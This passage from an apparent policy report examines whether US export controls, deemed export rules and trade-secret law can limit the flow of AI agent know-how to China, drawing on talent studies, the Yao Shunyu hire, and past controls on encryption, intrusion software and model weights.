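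### Where Chinese developers learned their trade

If tacit knowledge mattered greatly and existed only in American labs, Chinese labs would depend on people who had worked in the United States. The best evidence on this concerns DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the careers of the people named on the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, published by the Hoover Institution, adds two more papers.

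| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of DeepSeek's papers | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 | 80 |

So more than half of the authors have no recorded study or work outside China. Of the 49 in the first study with a US affiliation, 31 had it for just one year. The true share with a US affiliation may be even smaller, because Zegart and Johnston took affiliations from OpenAlex, a database of research papers, and some entries probably belong to other people with the same names. Their list of US employers includes a cancer centre, a children's hospital and a maker of fuel cells.

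However, the authors with American experience were among the most accomplished. In the update they averaged 4,108 citations, and most of them now work in China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. They cannot tell from their data how often that happens, because they started with people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers and so missed nearly everyone who stayed in America.

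Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China, were working at US institutions in 2019 and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Although few had left, one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot, a leading rival to US AI companies.

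The flow of new people into the United States has weakened much more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. These figures cover all nationalities. More researchers were still arriving than leaving in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The country relies heavily on people trained abroad. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites an estimate that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

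### Yao Shunyu's move to Tencent

The career of Yao Shunyu, an agent researcher, shows what know-how one person can carry. Born in 1998, he studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned his doctorate at Princeton. He proposed ReAct, the loop of reasoning and action that METR later used as its simple alternative to Claude Code. He joined OpenAI in June 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). A Chinese business column says he worked on agents there, including Deep Research (零态LT, 2026, *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边*).

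Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the WeChat app, recruited him in 2025. He joined in September according to Osawa, a reporter for The Information, but in December according to several Chinese accounts. Yu (2026) writes that Tencent announced in December that he would be its chief AI scientist and would report directly to its president, Martin Lau. He had therefore spent at most about a year and a half at OpenAI.

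According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*), he threw out a large amount of training data that did little good before Tencent released its Hy3 model. He also moved the team's attention from public leaderboards to users' experience, and had it design the model together with Tencent's Yuanbao app. In Tencent's own tests, Hy3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at office work and everyday services, and made about half as many common-knowledge errors as the preview version released in April 2026.

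These are choices about what to discard and what to measure, which is the kind of judgement that people learn on the job. None of these accounts suggests that Yao took files from OpenAI, and his best-known idea had been public for years. We also can't separate his contribution from the effects of Tencent's money and its other engineers. Deng (2026) reported in *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* that Yao was still answering concerns in June 2026 that the company was slow in AI.

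The next month Tencent said it had hired Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao and was also a former OpenAI researcher. By September he led the company's work on models that handle images as well as text, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). Hiring people who have worked together makes sense if MacKenzie and Spinardi are right that judgement belongs partly to a group, whose members check one another's ideas. Some companies go further and hire a whole team without buying its employer.

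US investment screening did not cover Yao's move because Tencent did not buy any part of OpenAI, and deemed export licences govern what a foreign employee may see but not where that employee works next. China has been more willing to restrict people directly, and has limited travel by some AI staff and placed limits on the founders of Manus.

### What trade-secret law and contracts add

American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Pellworth's test programs and design notes would qualify if the company guards them properly. Its engineers' general skills would not, so an engineer who leaves can use the skills she gained there but cannot take the files.

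Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was prosecuted over confidential files. Prosecutors said he began uploading them to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips and software behind Google's AI data centres. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

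The verdict may deter other employees, and each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison. But it came more than three and a half years after the first upload, and several generations of AI models appeared in that time. Prosecutors also had a record of what Ding had copied. They would have had a far weaker case against an engineer who had memorised the same designs, and no crime to charge if he had learned only how to build a data centre better.

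Contracts can cover some of this gap. Employers commonly require staff to keep information confidential, and some also use noncompete agreements, which forbid staff to join a competitor for a time. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some staff in Britain to noncompetes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Since know-how about agents ages quickly, a year away could remove much of its value to a rival. Pellworth's engineer, however, could join a competitor immediately after resigning, because California enforces almost no noncompete agreements.

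### The price of suspicion

Governments that treat foreign researchers as a risk may lose some of them. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, searches of electronic devices at the US border and high-profile indictments, many of which collapsed. They cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, was the most prominent of these efforts. It set out to fight economic espionage, but it also brought cases against academics over undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists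 were probably more likely to respond, and many who think about leaving never do. But the study also traced the addresses on published papers and found a steady rise in the number of Chinese-born scientists returning to China.

Scientists who stayed changed their work too. Many in the survey said they avoided applying for federal grants. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied life scientists in the United States after the National Institutes of Health began investigating links with China in 2018. The output of scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China, adjusted for its impact, fell relative to that of scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries.

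Neither study covers engineers at AI companies. Leading AI researchers seem to have been less inclined to leave, since 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample stayed. For AI, the larger loss may be people who never come. Suspicion is only one possible cause, because China now also offers researchers good jobs. The share of leading NeurIPS authors who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022.

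### What a short delay is worth

The evidence from DeepSeek makes it unlikely that restrictions on people could keep a skill out of China for good. Supporters of restrictions can reply that a delay would be enough. The best Chinese models trail by only a few months in cyber skills, so even two extra months would be a large addition. If GLM-5.3 had arrived eight months after Claude Mythos Preview instead of about six, software companies would have had a third more time to use the American model to find and repair flaws.

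This is a good argument for narrow measures. A researcher who knows the details of an unreleased model could save a rival months, and a period of paid leave would do her little harm. It is a weaker argument for broad suspicion of Chinese staff, because such suspicion can speed up the transfer it is meant to slow. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, ten people left for China in six years. If harsher treatment persuaded just ten of the other 87 to leave for China too, the number would double, and each would take years of experience that could not be recovered through export licensing.

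## How deemed export rules work

Suppose Pellworth has just hired the engineer on the temporary work visa, who is a Chinese citizen. US export rules don't forbid the company to employ him, but the deemed export rule applies to what he learns there, so Pellworth's compliance officer has to decide what he may read and discuss. She probably began before he arrived, because since 2011 employers applying for an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled foreign staff, have had to certify whether they need an export licence to share technology with the worker.

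She works through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in order, and most of the work concerns Pellworth's files rather than the engineer.

### Published work and open research

The EAR cover almost everything Pellworth owns. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies them to all items in the United States, including software and technology as well as goods. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department page that reproduces the legal text, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item. The information can take any form, including a drawing, a formula, a conversation or something a visitor sees. Pellworth's design notes are therefore technology, and the program that runs its agent is software.

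Published material is outside the EAR. Code or information counts as published once the public can get it with no restriction on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. The Codex command-line code and Ji's essay on Manus both qualify, so the new engineer and anyone in Beijing can read them. Apart from a few special cases, such as some encryption software and files for making guns, a company can release its own unclassified technology from the EAR by publishing it. Pellworth could therefore post its whole harness online, which would concern a government worried about rivals much more than one employee reading the code.

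The leaked source code of Claude Code may not count as published under these rules. Anthropic had not meant to release it and tried to stop the copying, so a lawyer could argue that restrictions on passing it on still applied.

Fundamental research is exempt too, if the researchers intend to publish the results. BIS defines it as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish, and on which the researchers have accepted no limits for commercial or national security reasons. Companies and universities can both use the exemption. If two Pellworth engineers were writing a paper on how to make broken programs for training agents, they could discuss their findings with a Chinese colleague before publishing it, even if they delayed publication briefly to protect a patent.

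The exemption ends for any result that Pellworth decides to keep secret, and it does not cover technology that goes into the research. If Pellworth gave its private source code to a university team for a publishable study, the study's results would be exempt but the code would not. The EAR also does not cover what a university teaches in its catalogue courses, so a Chinese student can take a class in building agents at an American university without anyone needing a licence.

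### The control list

Whatever is left is subject to the EAR but may not need a licence. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes items that may need a licence depending on where they are going. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and companies can send most EAR99 items to China without a licence.

No entry on the list names AI agents or harnesses. The entry for model weights has been removed, and encryption functions have separate rules. An ordinary harness is therefore likely to be EAR99, a category that also covers everyday goods such as pencils. BIS has described EAR99 technologies as low-technology consumer goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Reforms Sought by Key Lawmaker* summarises a congressional report that objected to this description because such items can be advanced and useful to an army. Software that helps a model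 find security holes in other people's computers supports that objection.

An EAR99 item can still need a licence if it is going to certain military and intelligence users or to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign organisations. If Pellworth learned that its engineer was passing code to a listed company, it could not protect itself by choosing not to investigate, because BIS treats wilful avoidance of facts as evidence of knowledge. BIS can also add an item to the control list temporarily while it settles the classification, or tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, as it told Anthropic in June 2026.

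Even when a product is on the list, the related know-how is usually controlled only in part. Most technology entries cover what is "required" for the product, which BIS limits to the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. In its example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. A manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with technologies A, B and C, and 400 MHz by adding D and E. Only D and E count as required technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five.

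This definition leaves general skill uncontrolled. Knowing how to organise a test suite, or how to stop an agent from repeating a mistake, is the equivalent of A, B and C, since the same knowledge serves any number of uncontrolled programs. The definition would also make an entry for harnesses hard to write, because BIS would need a threshold like the 400 MHz one. A benchmark score would be a poor choice. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same harness helped some models much more than others, so a harness could cross the threshold because its owner had switched models, with no change to its code.

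BIS can instead define an item by its purpose, as it does with aircraft specially designed for military use. It already defines "intrusion software" this way, as software that is designed to escape monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts or alters data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. BIS's control list covers certain tools for generating and delivering intrusion software, and technology for developing it.

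Most of Pellworth's code falls well outside this definition, which expressly excludes debuggers. But a security agent may prove that a vulnerability is real by writing a working attack. The module that produces those attacks could be a listed item, and so could the notes on how to improve it. The compliance officer should separate both from the rest of the repository and either consult a lawyer or ask BIS for a classification.

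### What counts as a release

For anything on the list, she next looks at how the engineer would come across it. Talking to him or letting him look at a screen is a release only if it reveals technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one. So if the engineer had permission to open the attack module but never did, Pellworth would not have released it. The company should lock the folder anyway, because it would struggle to prove that he never looked. If it gives him a password knowing that he will read the controlled code, it needs the same permission as it would to give him the code itself.

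Because object code is exempt inside the United States, the engineer may run a compiled program even if its source code is controlled. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* similarly advises staff that a foreign colleague may operate a controlled instrument without a licence but may need one to receive the technology behind it. Agents probably benefit less from the object code exemption than older software does, because developers write many of them in languages such as Python, which run directly from readable source, and the standing instructions for the model are plain text. Whether a query to a hosted model releases anything is disputed, and became the central legal issue in the 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

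The definition of a release used to be wider. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it also included applying abroad personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. Read literally, this could have covered an engineer who went home and used what he had learned in a new job. BIS rewrote its main definitions in a rule published in the Federal Register (2016), and the current text has no such clause. In 2018, Congress put deemed exports into the Export Control Reform Act, whose definitions, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, refer to a foreign person in the United States.

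An engineer who leaves for Shenzhen and explains a listed American technology to his new colleagues still needs a licence. But the skills that Yao Shunyu brought to Tencent, such as knowing which training data to throw away, don't fit the current wording of the rules well, because he could use them every day without describing anything he learned at OpenAI. Much of the tacit knowledge that Collins found moving between laser laboratories is also hard to describe as an item someone inspects or a message someone sends.

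### Whose nationality counts

US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are not foreign persons. A company is a foreign person if it is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there. A Chinese technology company's Californian subsidiary is therefore not a foreign person, but a Chinese engineer working for it on a temporary visa is.

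BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If Pellworth's new engineer had become a Canadian citizen after leaving China, a release to him would count as an export to Canada, and very few items need a licence for Canada. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the separate US rules for military items, are stricter. They treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

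The BIS test is easy to apply because a passport is usually enough to decide the result, but it is a crude measure of risk. The Canadian would pass even if he still worked part-time for a laboratory in Beijing, while a Chinese dissident who could never safely go home would fail.

Outside the United States, BIS lets a foreign company that already has permission to hold a technology share it, under some conditions, with a regular employee of another nationality. The company must screen him for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Such contacts include regular travel, business relationships and continuing pay. Under the regulation, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access" in these cases. A British customer of Pellworth's might therefore clear a Chinese employee by checking his ties, while Pellworth in San Francisco would have to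 apply for a licence to share the same file with him.

### What Pellworth's engineer may see

The last step is to check whether a licence requirement applies to China and whether an exception removes it. Exceptions are common. Casemine's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016) sets out one called TSU, which lets companies export bug fixes, mass-market software and the technology needed to operate a product. Another, for cybersecurity items, generally covers deemed exports to Chinese nationals but not to Iranian or North Korean nationals. It would probably cover the attack module as long as Pellworth had no reason to expect misuse.

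| Form of know-how | Likely classification | Does the engineer need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | EAR99, except perhaps the module that writes attacks | No for the ordinary code; an exception probably covers the module |
| Written designs and prompts | EAR99, except perhaps notes on developing attacks | No for the ordinary notes; an exception probably covers the rest |
| Run records, tests and environments | EAR99, unless they contain listed attack tools | Usually no |
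| Skill of engineers | Nothing to classify until somebody explains it, then usually EAR99 | No |
| Behaviour of the hosted service | He uses the agent without receiving its source code | No, on the usual reading |

So Pellworth can let a Chinese engineer read nearly everything on his first day. The rules are almost as permissive about e-mailing its harness to an ordinary software company in Shanghai, because an EAR99 item generally needs no licence in either case. The rules give the valuable set of 5,000 broken programs no extra protection, so Pellworth relies on its own secrecy agreements and passwords to keep it from competitors.

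### The wait for a licence

If BIS did put agent scaffolding on the list, companies like Pellworth would face a slow licensing process. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* sets out the timetable. BIS has nine days for a first review and may then refer the application to other agencies, which have 30 days to respond. If they disagree, the case goes up to interagency committees. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting the time BIS spends waiting for an applicant to answer questions.

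BIS took an average of 38 days to process licence applications of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, when it denied 2% of 37,943 applications, as MarineLink reported. In 2025 the average was 62 days for about 30,500 applications, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS calls this expeditious, and notes that the average was already 60 days in 2024 and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work in 2025. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) calls the rise since 2023 stark and attributes it to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff. The letter also cites reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. Both accounts can be right, because the average excludes applications still waiting to be processed.

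A 62-day wait is long for an agent company because harnesses become outdated quickly and a new engineer would have no access to the main repository for two months.

Deemed exports have made up a small share of export licence applications. The Commerce Department's inspector general counted about 846 deemed export applications in fiscal 2003, or 7% of the total. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the department had approved 822 deemed export licences in the previous fiscal year and rejected three. Most of the approvals allowed people from countries of concern to work with advanced computing, electronics, telecommunications or information security technology.

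A refusal rate below half a percent could mean that the department approved nearly everyone, or that companies did not apply for people they expected it to refuse. The department also attached security conditions to almost every licence, such as limits on what the person could see. But officials told GAO that their staff did not regularly visit companies to check that they were following those conditions. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* summarises a broader complaint from a House committee, which found that BIS granted an overwhelming majority of requests to export or release American software or technology to China.

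### Two decades of audits

GAO's 2002 report also looked at companies that never applied. The department had screened thousands of visa applications from people abroad and picked out 160 possible cases for its investigators, but it had no system for finding out what became of those cases. It did not screen thousands of people already in the country who were changing to a work visa.

In 2004 the inspector general's office recommended that BIS also consider a person's country of birth, so that no one could escape the rule by acquiring a second passport. BIS sought public comment on the idea in 2005. Universities and companies objected strongly. In 2006 BIS dropped the idea and asked an outside panel to rethink the whole rule.

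That panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, was led by Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin. In December 2007 it concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose, partly because many of the technologies it protected were already available abroad. The panel recommended a much shorter list of truly sensitive technologies, lighter treatment for organisations with a good record of protecting them, and a broader assessment of each person's ties to other countries. BIS still goes by a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency.

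The panel's advice would suit agent know-how better than the present rule. A short list could include a company's unreleased training environments and leave out the harness code that anyone can download, and an assessment of ties would catch the Canadian with the job in Beijing. The panel's approach would also be slower and more intrusive, and officials who look into a scientist's foreign friendships can easily repeat the mistakes of the China Initiative.

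BIS's choices about chips suggest that it would hesitate to apply the rule to AI engineers. In October 2022 the United States placed broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. But BIS and other agencies exempted deemed exports from those licensing requirements, so companies could show the controlled technology to Chinese staff in the United States without a license. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China Report Says*, the agencies feared that licensing would damage American companies' innovation and leadership, and thought that companies already had good reason to guard their secrets.

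Commerce OIG warned in October 2023, in *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)*, that the exemption could let the technology reach China's military. A year later, Commerce OIG (2024) found that BIS had still not minimised the risk. The auditors objected that BIS relied on companies' internal controls and had no programme for checking whether those controls worked, but they did not dispute the exemption itself. By contrast, when they sampled 76 of 17,801 approved applications for China under the ordinary licensing system, they found that none broke the rules.

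The exemption was reasonable if Chinese engineers add more to American chip companies than they take away, and research on where Chinese AI researchers settle offers some support for this. But BIS chose not to require licences for Chinese staff who work on chips, even though chip technology is much easier to define than agent know-how and was at the centre of American policy towards China. It therefore seems unlikely to require them for Chinese staff who write agent scaffolding.

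Staffing would be another obstacle. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) recommended that the Commerce Department improve its workforce planning. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016, although its workload had grown a great deal. Officials said that unstable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

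### Roth and the difficulty of enforcement

The best-known prosecution for sharing technology with foreign nationals inside the United States is the ITAR case against John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the project's technical data, and he took some of the material on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the work was restricted.

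In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the list of controlled military items. The appeals court disagreed in 2011 and held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

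Prosecutors had unusually good evidence. The Air Force contract restricted foreign participation, the data were clearly military, and a colleague had told Roth about the problem in advance. A manager at an agent company who described a listed technique to a Chinese colleague over lunch would leave no such evidence, and could truthfully say he did not know it was listed.

Companies have mostly faced modest fines for deemed exports of civilian technology. Intevac, a Californian manufacturer, agreed in 2014 to pay $115,000 over charges that included releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee. According to BIS, the company kept giving him access after realising it needed a licence and applying for one. Small penalties like this may lead a careful company to set up internal controls, but they would hardly deter one that expected to profit from ignoring the rule.

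BIS has been much more aggressive about goods. In fiscal 2025 it completed 1,840 checks on the users of American exports, 1,786 of them after a shipment had arrived. The prominent cases in its annual report involve chip-making equipment, servers and chip-design products. An inspector can count servers in a warehouse in Malaysia, but has no comparable way to check what someone shared in a conversation in San Francisco.

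### Britain, the European Union, Australia and Japan

America's allies use largely the same international control lists, so an ordinary harness would probably be unlisted there too. They differ more in how they treat a foreigner who is already in the country.

Britain has no general deemed export rule. It controls listed technology when somebody sends it abroad, and controls sharing within the country when the sender knows the technology is meant for weapons of mass destruction outside the UK. It relies more on vetting people before they arrive. Researchers and postgraduate students from many countries need government clearance to work on sensitive subjects. In the European Union, making listed technology available online to someone in China is an export, but explaining it to a Chinese colleague in Paris normally is not. Technical help for a visitor from outside the EU can need permission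 if it is linked to certain weapons or military uses.

Australia has moved closer to the American model. Since September 2024, supplying listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia has generally required a permit, and violations can be punished by up to ten years in prison. Permanent residents do not count as foreign, and the law exempts fundamental research. It also exempts citizens of about 25 friendly countries, so in practice it mainly affects people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

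Japan chose a test closer to what Augustine's committee wanted. Its government used to treat foreigners as residents once they had taken a job in Japan or lived there for six months, and companies could then share technology with them freely. In May 2022 it clarified that sharing listed technology with residents also requires permission if they are under strong foreign influence. This covers residents who work under contract for a foreign government or company, receive at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. The test also applies to Japanese citizens, so a Japanese professor with a second post at a Chinese university can fall under it. It normally doesn't cover a Chinese engineer who has settled in Tokyo and works only for a Japanese company.

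## What happened when software was put under export control

BIS has not put agent harnesses on its control list, but the US government has tried to control other software that, like a harness, is easy to copy. The oldest and best documented case is encryption. Later attempts covered hacking tools, a program for analysing satellite images and, in 2025, the weights of the most advanced AI models.

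### Encryption and the 40-bit key

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, under the same State Department rules as missiles, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. Officials set the limit by key length, and from 1992 companies could get quick approval to export certain programs with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key can take 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit key.

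Companies that openly sold software obeyed the export rules. Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

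People who gave software away were much harder to control. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than the export limit. In June 1991 he gave it to friends, who put it online, and it soon reached other countries. US Customs opened a criminal investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world were using PGP.

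Zimmermann's supporters also found a legal way to export the code of PGP, which the US government considered a weapon. The rules allowed books to be sent abroad, so in 1995 MIT Press printed the source code in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a new version and rebuilt the program. This was a small effort, taking about 70 people over 1,000 hours.

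Two academics challenged the rules in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, was a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle and its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system unlawfully restrained publication. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed the rules before the hearing, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

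*Junger v. Daley* did produce a lasting precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his computer law course website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for the electronic version if it contained encryption code. The trial judge sided with the government, reasoning that code mostly serves to make a computer do something. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the ruling. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may still regulate code for what it does if it has a strong enough reason.

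These cases would help a company that wanted to publish its harness, but they would be less help to one that wanted to e-mail private code to a customer in Shanghai, because Bernstein and Junger were both trying to make their work public. The government could find it especially hard to justify controls on an agent's standing instructions, because they are in plain English and look even more like ordinary speech than Snuffle did.

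By the time of the Junger ruling, the government had given up most of the control. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the EAR, and companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, and anyone could post encryption source code online after telling the government where it was. Foreign staff of American companies could also work on encryption without a licence. Encryption stayed on the control list, and BIS was still revising its licence exception for encryption products in a Federal Register (2021) rule.

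Foreign competition had made the old policy expensive. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. America's allies only partly supported the policy. They agreed in December 1998 to control mass-market products with keys above 64 bits, but six months later Germany announced that it would encourage its citizens to use strong encryption.

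Still, the control kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of the decade. This helped intelligence agencies, which benefit when millions of foreigners use weak default settings. Controlling agent know-how would be harder because the targets would be a few skilled laboratories that each need only one copy, and a laboratory like that would have got around the encryption control in 1995 by downloading PGP.

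In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

### Hacking tools and the people who fix flaws

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to keep common export control lists. Its members include the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe, but not China or Israel. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the lists, after reports that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

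The drafters controlled the tools for making, delivering and operating spying programs, and the technology for developing them. They left the programs themselves off the list, partly because a victim who carried an infected phone across a border would otherwise have exported one.

Security researchers objected most to the part on technology. Instructions for a small attack that proves a flaw is real can count as technology for developing intrusion software, whether they go to a criminal or to the company that has to fix the flaw. In May 2015 BIS proposed a version of the rule that required licences for every country except Canada and offered almost no exceptions. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover e-mails, bug reports and some in-person conversations. BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn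 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of Japan's version of the rule.

BIS abandoned its draft, and American officials brought security experts to help renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members agreed that the technology control would not cover "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. They also exempted "cyber incident response" so that defenders could share details of an attack in progress. Finally, they narrowed the control on software and excluded programs that only install updates the computer's owner has authorised.

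BIS published its new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. Most exports qualify for a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which would probably let Pellworth's Chinese engineer see its attack module. The exception is much narrower for government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also excludes most private customers there unless the export is for disclosing a flaw or responding to an attack. Microsoft objected that researchers who work together online often cannot tell whether a partner is acting for a government, but BIS kept the restriction.

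In Europe the control had some effect on the companies that prompted it. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it the following year, after a hacker published the company's internal files. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which made Gamma's spying software, with selling it to Turkey without a licence. The United States used a blunter method on NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. In November 2021 BIS put the company on the Entity List, so it could restrict American supplies to NSO without defining spyware.

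An agent that only finds flaws probably falls outside the intrusion software control, which covers software specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software. A general model that can write an attack was not specially designed to do so. Pellworth's attack module is more likely to be covered, and the 2017 exemptions would not help much because they apply to technology and the module is software. Pellworth could therefore send a customer a full account of a flaw, but would need a licence or an exception to send the module that turned the flaw into an attack.

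This way of drafting suits attack tools that are separate products, but it works badly when a strong general model can do the same job in an ordinary harness. The control could require a licence for a small company's specialised module but not for the general model that made the module nearly unnecessary.

### Software for reading satellite images

In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on controlling a long list of emerging technologies, including computer vision and neural networks in general, and many AI companies feared a sweeping rule. The control it issued in January 2020 was far narrower and covered one kind of program.

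The definition, reproduced by the law firm Akin Gump (2020), covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model good at recognising images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data automatically. The software also needed four features. It had to let a user pick out examples of an object on the screen, adjust those examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation, and train the network on them. Fourth, the trained network had to find new objects by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2020), another law firm.

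BIS put the software in the 0Y521 series, a temporary part of the control list created in 2012, which let the agency impose the control immediately and collect comments afterwards. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and BIS judged each application on its merits. JD Supra (2020) pointed out that a foreign investor in a company that made such software might also need to go through CFIUS review.

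A company could easily tell whether the control covered its program, but it could also escape the control by leaving out one of the four features. Researchers abroad didn't need the American software anyway. A team led from Wuhan University had published DOTA in 2018, a collection of 2,806 aerial images with more than 188,000 labelled objects, each outlined at the angle it appeared. Anyone could use it to train a network to find ships and aircraft facing in any direction.

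The control also depended on allies, because a temporary entry lapses unless BIS extends or replaces it. BIS (2021) extended it for a second year and explained that the United States had proposed the control to the Wassenaar members. They had not adopted it a year later, when BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended it again, to 5 January 2023. Any extension beyond that third year required a senior Commerce official to find that it was in the national interest. Without an extension or replacement, the software would become EAR99, like an ordinary harness.

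In May 2024, BIS's published table still included the entry for the image software. But it also included one for a type of epoxy whose control was due to expire in 2016, so the table is poor evidence that anyone still needed a licence for the software.

### Closed model weights

The January 2025 control on model weights was the first US attempt to license the most advanced AI models. It was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips. BIS gave the spread of AI agents as one reason for concern, since agents could help people with little training write code or use scientific tools. But the rule created a new entry, 4E091, for weights alone, and did not require licences for harnesses or for the methods of building agents.

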